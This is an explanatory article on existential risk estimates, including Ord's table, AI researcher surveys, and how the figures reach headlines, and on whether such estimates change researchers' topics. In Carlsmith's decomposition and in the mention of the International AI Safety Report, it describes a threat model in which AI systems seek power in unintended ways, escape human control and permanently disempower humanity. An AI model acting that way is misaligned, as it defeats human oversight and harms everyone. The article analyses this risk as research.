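# Whether estimates of existential risk change what researchers work on

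## The question, and the steps from a number to a changed research topic

An existential risk is the chance that some event will kill everyone or permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. Since about 2008, philosophers, forecasters and survey teams have put numbers on this chance for artificial intelligence, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and natural events such as asteroid impacts. Research-priority organisations, which rank the world's problems by importance and try to move researchers or money towards the most important ones, use these numbers to argue that more people should work on the largest risks. Few people have studied whether researchers change what they work on in response.

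### Terms

Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe, and an estimate of it means little without a time period. A risk of 0.1% every year adds up to about 7% between now and 2100 (1 − 0.999^74), so two people who quote "0.1%" and "7%" may agree.

A global catastrophe is a smaller thing, although still worse than anything in living memory. It kills a large share of humanity, often defined as 10%, and the survivors can recover. Take a pandemic that kills one person in ten. More than 800 million people die, but over seven billion remain, with their farms, hospitals and libraries, and their great-grandchildren might live much as people live today. Now take a pandemic that kills everyone. It kills about ten times as many people, and there are no great-grandchildren. Most of the people who worry specifically about existential risk do so because of that second loss. (Extinction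 is also only one form of existential catastrophe. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify too, even with billions of people living under it.)

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the economist describes a project that asked separately about human extinction and about the death of at least 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The domain experts gave an average probability of 6% for extinction from any source by 2100. The superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, put it at 1%.

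Each of those figures is a risk estimate, which is a stated probability that a named threat (here, all threats together) will cause a catastrophe within a named period. A credence is a person's own degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The difference matters because a reader can see the experts' 6%, understand how Karger's project arrived at it, and still hold a credence of 0.5%.

### Four links

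For an estimate to change what a researcher works on, the researcher has to see the estimate, believe it, rank the problem higher as a result, and then change his or her work.

Suppose a virologist called Marta runs a small laboratory that studies how seasonal influenza evades vaccines. A forecasting group publishes an estimate of 3% for an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic by 2100. (Marta, the group and the figure are all invented.)

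She may never see the figure. It appears in a philosophy book and on an internet forum, she reads neither, and her colleagues talk about next winter's strains. Or she may see only a headline about worried scientists that leaves out the number.

If she does see the estimate, she may not believe it. She can think of several reasons why a virus would fail to reach every island, so she raises her credence only from 0.01% to 0.02% and decides that the forecasters are alarmists. The estimate would also have no effect if Marta had thought 3% all along. This case is easier to overlook, because a survey would find that she agrees with the forecasters even though they hadn't influenced her.

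If she believes the 3% estimate, whether she should rank engineered pandemics above influenza vaccines still depends on how much her own work would lower the risk, which the estimate does not include. If her career's work would cut the risk by one part in a million, the chance of catastrophe would fall by three in a hundred million, or 240 lives on average among the eight billion people now living. If her work would cut it by one part in a billion, the average is about a quarter of one life, and influenza vaccines are clearly the better choice. Two virologists can therefore believe the same estimate and rank the problem in opposite ways without either being mistaken. They might also disagree about neglectedness (how few people or how little money already go to the problem) or about how much the unborn should count.

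Marta may rank engineered pandemics first and still keep working on influenza, because she has four years left on a grant, two doctoral students halfway through their projects, and freezers full of influenza samples. Her stated priority, the problem she says matters most, has changed, but her revealed priority, the problem she spends her working time on, has not. She might also add a paragraph about catastrophic pandemics to her next grant application and run the experiments she had already planned. Anyone tracking her work by keyword would then record a change, even though her experiments were the same.

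The share of researchers who change their work this way is the product of the shares who pass each step. If half of a thousand virologists came across the estimate, half of those believed it, half of the believers ranked the problem higher, and half of that group changed their work, about sixty of the thousand would have moved. (These fractions are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones in a single group of researchers.) A study can therefore find a large effect on belief even when the effect on work is close to zero. The calculation also leaves out researchers who change topics without passing through every step in order. Marta, for example, could enter the field because a friend had a vacancy or because an argument with no number in it persuaded her.

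Researchers can also come to believe an estimate after they have chosen their work. Suppose Marta takes a job at a biosecurity institute because it is the only permanent post in her city, spends two years among people who think the risk is 3%, and comes to think so too. A survey of her field would show that scientists who think the risk is high work on engineered pandemics and those who think it is low do not. We would expect the same result if estimates drove people's choices, although Marta's belief came from her job.

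Timing causes a similar confusion. Suppose Marta reads the estimate in March and switches topics in September. Her switch is a counterfactual change only if she would have stayed with influenza had she never read the estimate. She might have switched anyway, for example because a new government programme for pandemic research opened in June. Nobody can observe what Marta would have done without the estimate, but an experimenter can show it to a randomly chosen half of a few hundred virologists and compare what the two halves are working on some years later. The new programme would affect both halves equally, so a difference too large to be chance would come from the estimate.

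### The 2020 proposal

In June 2020 someone proposed a study of researchers along roughly these lines. *What prevents researchers from prioritising x-risk?* was a pitch for a half-hour session at an online conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good ("x-risk" is their shorthand for existential risk). The author observed that most of the movement's organisations concerned with the long-term future advocate and support research on existential risk, presumably hoping that information and resources will shift researchers' views and efforts. The author was sure that research existed on broadly analogous questions, but knew of none on what researchers already believed about these risks, whether information and support changed their beliefs or actions, or what kept them from prioritising the risks.

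The plan began with a survey of beliefs. Economists often pay survey participants for accuracy, but this is hard to do for questions about extinction because nobody would be left to collect the payment. The author suggested paying participants for answers close to expert opinion instead. Participants might also estimate a small everyday risk, such as the chance that lightning strikes a randomly chosen person that day. Someone who answers 2% probably doesn't handle small probabilities well, so the analyst could give less weight to their answer about extinction.

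The next question, about trade-offs, was how many statistical lives saved with certainty would be as good as a 1% reduction in existential risk next year. (A statistical life is one death averted on average in a large group, where nobody can say whose.) The answers would show how respondents rank outcomes rather than what they believe, but the wording needs fixing because two researchers with the same values could read "1%" differently and give answers a thousandfold apart. If both count only people now alive, the one who takes it to mean one percentage point should answer about 80 million, and the one who takes it to mean a hundredth of a yearly risk of 0.1% should answer about 80,000.

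The last stage in the 2020 proposal was a field experiment. The author would measure how much participants were willing to pay for "evidence and support", and then provide it. The evidence might be the estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. The support would be suggestions from research-priority organisations for reorienting their research. Participants would answer survey questions immediately afterwards and again some years later. The author also suggested two outcomes that did not rely on self-reports, the number of articles participants produced on existential risk and their donations to relevant charities.

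Those last two make the idea valuable. A questionnaire can record only stated priorities, and ticking a box that says extinction matters requires no sacrifice. Articles come closest to a record of working time, but they appear years late, so a count of them would miss a researcher who had changed topics and not yet published. Donations cost money, but a scientist can give to a biosecurity charity every month without ever changing an experiment. Willingness to pay for the information instead shows how much researchers want to know about the risk, which bears on whether they would ever come across an estimate outside an experiment.

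The plan had two serious gaps as a test of whether numbers change research. The author called it a field experiment but described no random assignment or comparison group, so it could have found changes without showing that the material caused them. Charging for the material would make this worse if only the people who paid received it, since they would already be drifting towards the subject. The other gap is that participants would get both Ord's numbers and practical advice. If they then wrote more about existential risk, the advice alone might be the cause. Comparing four groups would separate the two effects: one given the estimates, one given the advice, one given both and one given neither.

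The author was also undecided about whom to study. Academic conferences seemed the best setting but were not practical in the short term. The alternative was a survey by personal email, though the author recognized that people who reply may differ from those who don't. One reader asked whether the study would cover all researchers or only those in the most relevant fields, such as AI, biotechnology and international relations. The same reader warned that participants might anchor on Ord's figures, and doubted the payment scheme because people rewarded for matching experts on existential risk might give the high answers they expect from such experts. Marta's answer would then be a better guide to what she thinks the experts believe than to her own view.

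The author is unidentified, and there is no known report of this trial, or a similar one with researchers, taking place. Someone may have attempted one without publishing it.

Later surveys have studied parts of this question in other groups. The University of York's *Existential risks. Who knows?*, an undated project of the psychologist Rob Jenkins, asks anyone who is over 18 and fluent in English for their views on threats to humanity. It surveys belief in the general population and does not test the effect of giving people a risk estimate. In March 2026, Harvard hosted a talk, discussion and question session on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results of identical surveys of the audience before and after the event. Among the 89 people whose two responses could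 be matched, the median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI was 70% after the event, and 96% agreed that reducing it should be a global priority. However, the respondents had come to hear about the book, and the surveys measured their beliefs and priorities rather than their work. The surveys also did not separate the effect of a risk estimate from the effect of the arguments around it.

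### Three views

Some people think researchers should use risk estimates to choose their topics, because effort does the most good where it can remove the most risk. Others think the estimates are too unreliable for this, so a ranking based on them could easily lead researchers to the wrong problem. A third group thinks skills, careers and funding decide what researchers study, whatever the estimates are.

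Someone can find more than one of these positions persuasive. Michael Aird's *The importance and challenges of estimating existential risk* (2020), another pitch for the same conference, argues that anyone who wants to set priorities among these risks needs estimates, both of the risks and of how much various actions would reduce them. Aird also thought such estimates were extremely rare and extremely hard to make or judge, and he worried both about people who ignore expert views and about people who rely on them too heavily.

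The view about skills, careers and funding also differs from the other two in that it is about what researchers do, while they are about what researchers ought to do. If someone ran the 2020 experiment properly and Marta's colleagues wrote the same papers with Ord's numbers as without them, that would be good evidence that other factors determined what they worked on, but it wouldn't show whether they should have changed topics.

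## How the estimates are made and presented

The one-in-six figure that the 2020 proposal would have shown to researchers is one philosopher's judgement. Other published figures come from counting past disasters, multiplying a series of probabilities, or using questionnaires. Marta, the influenza virologist, would see each of them presented as the probability of a threat, but how much she should believe it depends on how it was made.

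### Ten ways to get a number

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Some concern extinction and others concern the collapse of civilisation or something smaller, because they examined only how people arrive at a probability, not how severe the outcome would be.

They gave each method an informal mark, from Very Low to High, on four criteria. Rigour is how well the method uses the little evidence there is. Uncertainty is how well it lets people state how unsure they are. Accessibility is whether a small research group could carry it out. Utility is whether the result helps set priorities and whether scientists and the public take it seriously.

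| Method | Where the number comes from | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Humanity's place in its own history, with no evidence about any hazard | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Toy models | Past frequencies, extended to larger or unprecedented events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | A diagram of the failures that together would cause a disaster | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
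| Bayesian networks | A similar diagram in which failures can influence one another | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted scientific models | Climate, epidemic or asteroid models built for other purposes | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual judgement | One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | The median or average of many opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
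| Weighted surveys | The same, with more weight for people with a better record | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | Experts who train, give reasons and revise their answers | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | The prices at which people bet | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The three methods rated best overall (Bayesian networks, adapted models and structured elicitation) are all hard for a small group to use, and as of 2020 nobody had applied a Bayesian network directly to existential risk. In practice, 45% of the sources relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source on artificial intelligence, which many people in this field think is the largest threat.

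The analytical arguments need the least evidence. The best known is the doomsday argument, which treats the present as a random moment in human history. On that assumption, there is a 2.5% chance that we live in the last 2.5% of that history. In that case, the past 200,000 years make up at least 97.5% of the total, leaving at most about 5,100 years to come (200,000 × 2.5/97.5). Beard and colleagues cite this as a chance of less than 2.5% that humanity will fail to last another 5,100 years. They also cite a different version that gives a 20% chance of not surviving the next century. The two versions make different assumptions about how long human history might be and how many people it might contain, and no observation could show which assumptions are right.

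Toy models at least begin with events that have happened. For asteroids, researchers can count past impacts and work out how often they occur. For something that has never happened, such as a biological attack that kills billions, they can look at how quickly attacks become rarer as the number of deaths rises and assume that the pattern continues. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the extrapolated part of the pattern, where there are no data.

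### How long humans have already survived

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) also starts from the 200,000 years, but it estimates only how high the yearly risk from nature could have been, given that we are still here.

Suppose natural causes had the same chance, m, of wiping out humanity every year. The chance of surviving one year would be 1 − m, and the chance of surviving 200,000 years in a row would be (1 − m)^200,000, which for small m is almost exactly e^(−200,000m). If m were 1 in 10,000, this would be e^(−20), or about two in a billion. Humanity has survived for about 200,000 years, which would have been very unlikely at that level of risk, so the true risk is almost certainly lower.

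The upper bound on m, the yearly risk of extinction, depends on how unlikely we allow humanity's 200,000-year survival to have been. If the chance of surviving that long is set at 10%, then e^(−200,000m) = 0.1, which gives m = 2.303/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. The paper calls the risk "likely" to be below that. If the chance is set at one in a million, m is about 1 in 14,000 a year, and the paper calls the risk "almost guaranteed" to be lower. The genus *Homo* has survived roughly ten times as long, about two million years, which lowers the 10% bound to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century.

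The 10% in this calculation is the chance that people would have lasted this long if the yearly risk had been 1 in 87,000. It is easily mistaken for the chance that the risk is that high, which would depend on what someone believed before looking at the record.

Humanity's survival so far may be weak evidence that the risk is low, because any species that estimates its own extinction risk will find an unbroken record of survival, however dangerous its planet was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered this survivorship bias and concluded that it was unlikely to affect the bounds. They also found the bounds consistent with evidence from outside the human record, including the extinction rates of other mammals and the frequency of mass extinctions.

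The argument covers only natural risks, because it assumes that the danger this century is about the same as in the previous two thousand centuries. That seems fair for asteroids but is plainly false for nuclear weapons, which have existed only since 1945. Putting 81 years into the same equation gives an upper bound of nearly 3% a year, or about 94% over a century, which is too high to be useful. Engineered viruses have an even shorter record, and superhuman AI has none. The 2025 article *Extinction of the human species* points out that further breakthroughs will probably make more devastating weapons possible.

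Near misses can add a little information to a short record. Beard and colleagues borrow an example from the risk modeller Gordon Woo, in which asteroids of a certain size strike the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year. A century of observation would most likely include no strikes (a 67% chance), in which case an analyst who counted only strikes would underestimate the risk. Counting the asteroids that passed close by as well would give a better estimate. Some scholars have similarly used nuclear false alarms and crises, although they still have to judge how close each one came to war.

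### Multiplying the steps of an argument

When a catastrophe has no historical record, researchers can break it into steps and estimate the probability of each. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, does this for the risk that, by 2070, AI systems will seek power in ways their makers did not intend and people will permanently lose control of the future. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

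| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms people at powerful tasks such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that makes plans with an understanding of the world | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to use | 40% | 21% |
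| Some of the systems in use do seek power in such ways and cause enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. In May 2022, about a year after he first made the report public, he added that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

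A risk estimate can double without much change in a person's views. If someone raises each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points, the product becomes 12%, and if they lower each by ten points, it becomes 2%. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of the third step, for example, is 40% or 50%.

Breaking the argument into steps lets critics identify the step they reject, which they can't do with a bare 5%. Someone who doubts only that unintended power-seeking would grow to disempower everybody can change that step's 40% to 4%, which lowers the total to about 0.5%. People can also gather evidence on one step at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to a list of closely related claims and examines the evidence for some of them.

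Two people can break an estimate into the same steps and still disagree. Beard and colleagues describe a dispute over experiments that make influenza viruses more transmissible in order to study them. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the chance that such work would start a pandemic by combining the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance that biosecurity then fails. Ron Fouchier, who had run such experiments himself, used the same model, but his result differed from theirs by a factor of more than ten million.

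Carlsmith's total also deliberately excludes other ways AI might cause a catastrophe, such as a war fought with it. He set aside the question of how people could lower the risk.

### Toby Ord's table

Ord published the best-known set of figures in *The Precipice*. They are his own estimates of the chance that each source causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years of 2020. For slow processes such as climate change, he counts a catastrophe if the point of no return falls within the century, even if the catastrophe itself comes later.

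| Source | Ord's estimate, next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
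| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| **All risks from human activity** | **1 in 6** |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

The estimates in these rows have different kinds of support. Astronomers have tracked most of the large asteroids near the Earth. The estimate for all natural risks, 1 in 10,000, is close to the bound of 1 in 8,700 that Ord and two co-authors derived from two million years of survival. For AI, Ord started from the view, common among experts in the field, that there is about an even chance of developing systems that outperform people at almost every task within the century. His estimate of one in ten therefore implies about a one in five chance of catastrophe once such systems exist. The one in five is his judgement, and he had no frequency or model to derive it from.

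Beard and colleagues rate individual judgement Very Low for how it handles uncertainty, mainly because people are overconfident and tend to look for evidence that they are right. They think the problem gets worse when someone's name is attached to the estimate. A few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, but few people who have published estimates report having had such training.

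Ord was more open about his uncertainty than most. He wrote that readers should treat each figure as the right order of magnitude, and that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. This hardly matters for the smaller rows, but AI accounts for over half of the total. If the AI figure alone were three times higher, the total would be more than one in three, and if it were three times lower, the total would be about one in eight.

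His figures also allow for the effort that he expected humanity to make. Other authors often make a different assumption. Beard and colleagues generally read an estimate as assuming "business as usual", where people go on reducing the risk about as much as they do now. Suppose two people agree about how dangerous engineered viruses are, and agree that governments will soon spend heavily on defences. One might say 3% and the other 6% because only the first counted the spending. A very persuasive estimate could also turn out wrong because enough people read it and acted.

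Ord reviewed the main threats in a 2024 talk. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book, because the most extreme emissions paths had become less plausible, and that the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, he saw some developments that raised the risk and others that lowered it. Few people who repeat his "one in six" estimate mention these changes.

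Marta would probably look first at the two rows on pandemics. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at more than 300 times the risk from natural ones, which she works on. Even if one or both figures were off by a factor of three, a large gap would remain. The order of her two options therefore looks much more reliable than either figure, as long as she trusts Ord's general picture of what an engineered virus could do.

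### Surveys of AI researchers

Asking many people is a natural way to rely less on one person's judgement. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants.

Participants were asked to imagine that "high-level machine intelligence" exists at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each participant also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random.

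| Question, 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control future advanced AI causes such an outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The first question again, limited to the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
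| Chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Only one of the four questions has a deadline. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace argues that this does little harm to the headline result, since anyone who sees a 5% chance within a century must see at least a 5% chance over all time. She is right about that, but a researcher who answers 5% to the question without a deadline might be thinking of the year 2400. The last question is conditional on such machines being built, so if someone who doubts they ever will be answers 5%, that implies an overall risk well below 5%.

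The means are higher than the medians because a minority of researchers give very high answers. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%, as in the first row, although four of the five answered 10% or below. Someone can truthfully quote the mean to alarm an audience or the median to calm it, but neither figure shows how widely AI researchers disagree.

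Multiplying medians can also give a misleading estimate. Suppose three people are asked how likely it is that superhuman AI will arrive and, if it does, how likely it is to kill everyone. The first answers 10% and 90%, the second 90% and 10%, and the third 50% and 50%. The median answer to each question is 50%, which suggests a risk of 25%. But their individual overall estimates are 9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%. Beard and colleagues warn about this problem, which could arise if someone used median poll answers for Carlsmith's six steps.

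In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer was an even chance or better for every trait except taking actions to attain power. This suggests that many AI researchers would give Carlsmith's fourth step a lower probability than he did, though his question was slightly different because he had already assumed that such systems existed and were hard to make safe.

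AI Impacts collected answers for the next round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business-news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10% and that the mean was 18.3%. Across all three direct questions, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The year by which researchers saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2047 to 2042.

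The doubling of the median is less dramatic than it looks. People like round numbers, so they tend to answer 5% or 10% and seldom 7%. Across the three direct questions in 2023, about 47% of researchers gave 10% or more. Once that share passed half, the median was bound to jump to 10%, and a rise to 51% was enough. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, went up by about two points. (The answers also date from before the whole of 2025 and 2026, so they are a poor guide to what AI researchers think now.)

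A survey of this kind records whatever people type in, whereas structured elicitation is meant to improve their answers first. In unpublished work described by Beard and colleagues, David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease in 2018 about the chance that a natural disease would kill a billion people. At first they disputed that this could happen. Manheim pointed out that other natural events could have catastrophic effects, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not, and had them think through what properties it would need. By the end they largely agreed with one another, and only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop the disease in time. None of them was willing to be quoted, because they thought that even discussing the subject might damage their reputations. These specialists were much like Marta, and Manheim would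 not have learned most of what they came to think by emailing them one anonymous question.

Beard and colleagues wanted more of this, particularly for AI. They recommended the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 AI experts, held in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if things went on as usual. With pragmatic measures to reduce the risks, five were still above 10%.

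The study counts a million deaths or a financial loss of 100 billion dollars as catastrophic, which helps explain why its results sound far worse than anything in the AI Impacts surveys. A global catastrophe defined as the death of 10% of humanity would involve more than 800 times as many deaths, and a bad hurricane can cause a 100 billion dollar loss without threatening civilisation. The method is better than a plain survey, but the study answers a different question, and its figures cannot be converted into a probability of extinction.

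### From the estimate to the headline

Most people see only a phrase, not a table or questionnaire, and the phrase usually omits the information needed to interpret the estimate.

"One in six" is the most successful of these. Ord compared it to Russian roulette, which anyone can picture, and it sounds like a rough estimate, whereas "16.7%" would suggest a measurement. But it leaves out the hundred-year period, the possible factor-of-three error and the effort he assumed would go into reducing the risk. It also doesn't show where the risk comes from, so someone could hear it and go to work on asteroids, which account for only about one part in 170,000 of the total.

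"P(doom)" is shorthand among AI researchers for a person's probability that AI will lead to disaster. Researchers have not agreed on what "doom" means or what period the probability covers. In September 2026 Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, and newspapers reported a number of these estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the same company, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% "within the next decade". The body of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this accurately, but the summary at the top gives the period as "this decade", which had only three or four years left. If the risk were spread evenly, 10% over ten years would be about 4% over four.

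Other figures can't be compared directly because they cover different periods or don't state one. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) wrote of "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, but gave no period in that sentence. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Irving's figure beside a reported 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, which covers three years and assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Spread evenly over its period, Williams's figure is a risk of about 33% a year, Hubinger's is at least 1%, and Ord's one in ten for AI is about 0.1%. Irving's can't be converted without a period. A list of the totals alone would show 10% for both Hubinger and Ord, although Hubinger's yearly risk is at least ten times Ord's.

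Caveats are also easily lost. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, as telling the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". In the same remarks, he said that nobody knows how to estimate it. The estimate is short enough to fit in a headline, where it can appear without the caveat that takes away most of its force.

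A bare percentage also doesn't explain how the disaster would happen. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* observes that the numbers sounded precise, then mostly discusses how software could kill 8.3 billion people. Carlsmith's six steps attempt to explain this, but a reader who saw only "5%" could not work out what the steps were.

Michael Aird built a public database of existential risk estimates because people kept citing the same few numbers. In 2020, members of the effective altruism movement still often referred to an informal 2008 survey with about fifteen participants. Aird included every estimate he could find of existential risk, or of something similar, and invited others to add more. Readers can use the database to see that respectable estimates of the same threat differ widely.

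People may mistakenly count each row in a list like this as an independent opinion. Aird himself said that many of the estimates were quick guesses, that those who make them tend to worry about these risks more than most people do, and that many had worked together or read one another's work. Ten rows at around 10% might represent two or three independent opinions. Language models have since made this overlap harder to spot. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the first AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers, and warns that the answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls of experts. A researcher who reads the survey and then asks a chatbot for a second opinion may therefore get an answer based on the same survey.

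The Doomsday Clock does not use probabilities. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* introduced it in 1947, at seven minutes to midnight, and a board of experts now resets it each January according to how close they think humanity is to destroying itself. In 2025 they moved it from 90 seconds to 89. That one-second change is hard to interpret because the scale has no units, the board combines nuclear war, climate change, biology and AI in one reading, and midnight has no date. The clock did not move during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which was over before the board could act. The clock gets attention, and it may well show whether a group of experts is more worried than last year, but nobody could use it to choose between two threats.

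The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses one set of words for how probable something is and another for how confident its authors are in that judgement, a practice Beard and colleagues admire. Someone using this approach for existential risk could write that a catastrophe from AI is unlikely, but that they have very low confidence in that judgement. A 5% estimate on its own doesn't show whether it is based on very little evidence or on a thousand similar cases.

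RAND, an American research organisation, assessed six threats for the US government in 2024: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It discussed the likelihood and consequences of each, and how the risk might change over the coming decade, but did not combine them into a single figure. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes how AI systems might escape human control. It says that experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and does not put a number on the likelihood.

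Leaving out the number is honest when there is no good way to estimate it, and it keeps a guess from spreading further than its author intended. But it also makes it harder for readers to decide what to work on. Aird pointed out that a "remote possibility" could mean one in a billion, which Marta might reasonably ignore, or one in a hundred, which might be a reason to change fields.

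## The case for directing researchers by the size of the risk

Some threats appear to be thousands of times more likely than others to lead to an existential catastrophe. People who want risk estimates to direct research argue that most researchers don't know this, and that most want their work to matter. Telling them costs very little, so it could do a lot of good for the money.

### The argument

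The claim that some threats are much more likely than others has the most evidence behind it. In Ord's table, AI is a hundred million times as likely as a stellar explosion to cause a catastrophe this century. Those are one philosopher's judgements, but Karger's tournament also found large differences between threats. He told 80,000 Hours that it had between 80 and 100 experts and about 100 superforecasters.

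| Cause of human extinction by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | About the same |

The experts' estimates of the risks from AI and nuclear war are seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters'. But the experts rate the risk from AI 6 times as high as the risk from nuclear war, and the superforecasters rate it 5.4 times as high, so someone choosing between the two problems would reach almost the same conclusion with either group's estimates.

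There is much less evidence about what researchers know. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* claims that most people never consider which global problems most need attention, and instead work on whichever one first interests them. Its author took up climate change as a teenager because people were talking about it. The claim sounds right for a teenager, but a scientist like Marta has thought hard about her own field. She may still have no idea how its worst case compares with nuclear war or AI.

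Researchers also differ in how much they want their work to matter. *A framework for comparing global problems*, another 80,000 Hours article, argues that the choice of problem "may be the single biggest determinant" of how much good a career does. This is a strong reason to look at the estimates for someone who chose science to help people, but a weak one for someone who studies viruses because they find them beautiful. Most scientists probably have some of both motives. The argument doesn't depend on persuading all of them, because publishing a table of estimates takes the same work whether it leads one virologist in ten to change topic or one in a thousand.

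Aird, who built the public database of estimates, wrote in *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020) that he believed the figures from the informal 2008 survey had played a role in his own change of career. This is one person's recollection, but supporters hope the same will happen on a larger scale.

### What one more researcher adds

80,000 Hours compares problems by multiplying how large, how neglected and how solvable each one is. Its *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* puts annual spending at about $300 billion on global health and under $100 million on factory farming, which makes factory farming over 1,000 times more neglected. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* defines solvability as the percentage of a problem that people would expect to solve by doubling the resources. That might be 10% to 100% for an easy problem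 and only 1% for a slow one.

For threats to humanity's existence, the calculation is roughly:

value of one more researcher = risk × share of that risk one more researcher removes × value at stake

The share of the risk that one more researcher would remove is the hardest part to estimate. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that research usually has logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of resources achieves about as much as the last. Going from 100 researchers to 200 would then help as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If the benefit from n researchers is k × ln(n) plus a constant, adding one more researcher brings a benefit of about k/n. If every doubling removes 10% of the risk, k is 0.144, and a researcher joining a field of 1,000 removes about 1/7,000 of the risk.

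Some evidence supports this pattern. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had arrived at a steady pace while the resources going into science grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States have also risen in roughly a straight line while spending rose exponentially. But Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a logarithmic pattern only in mature fields and a square-root pattern in new ones, and much of the research on existential risk is new.

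Now take two invented threats. Threat A has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and 1,000 people work on it. Threat B has a 0.1% chance and 10,000 people. Suppose that doubling either field would remove the same share of its risk. A is 100 times as likely, and one more person makes ten times as much difference there, so a new researcher does 1,000 times as much good on A as on B. (If both fields followed the square-root pattern instead, with the same constant, the ratio would be about 316.)

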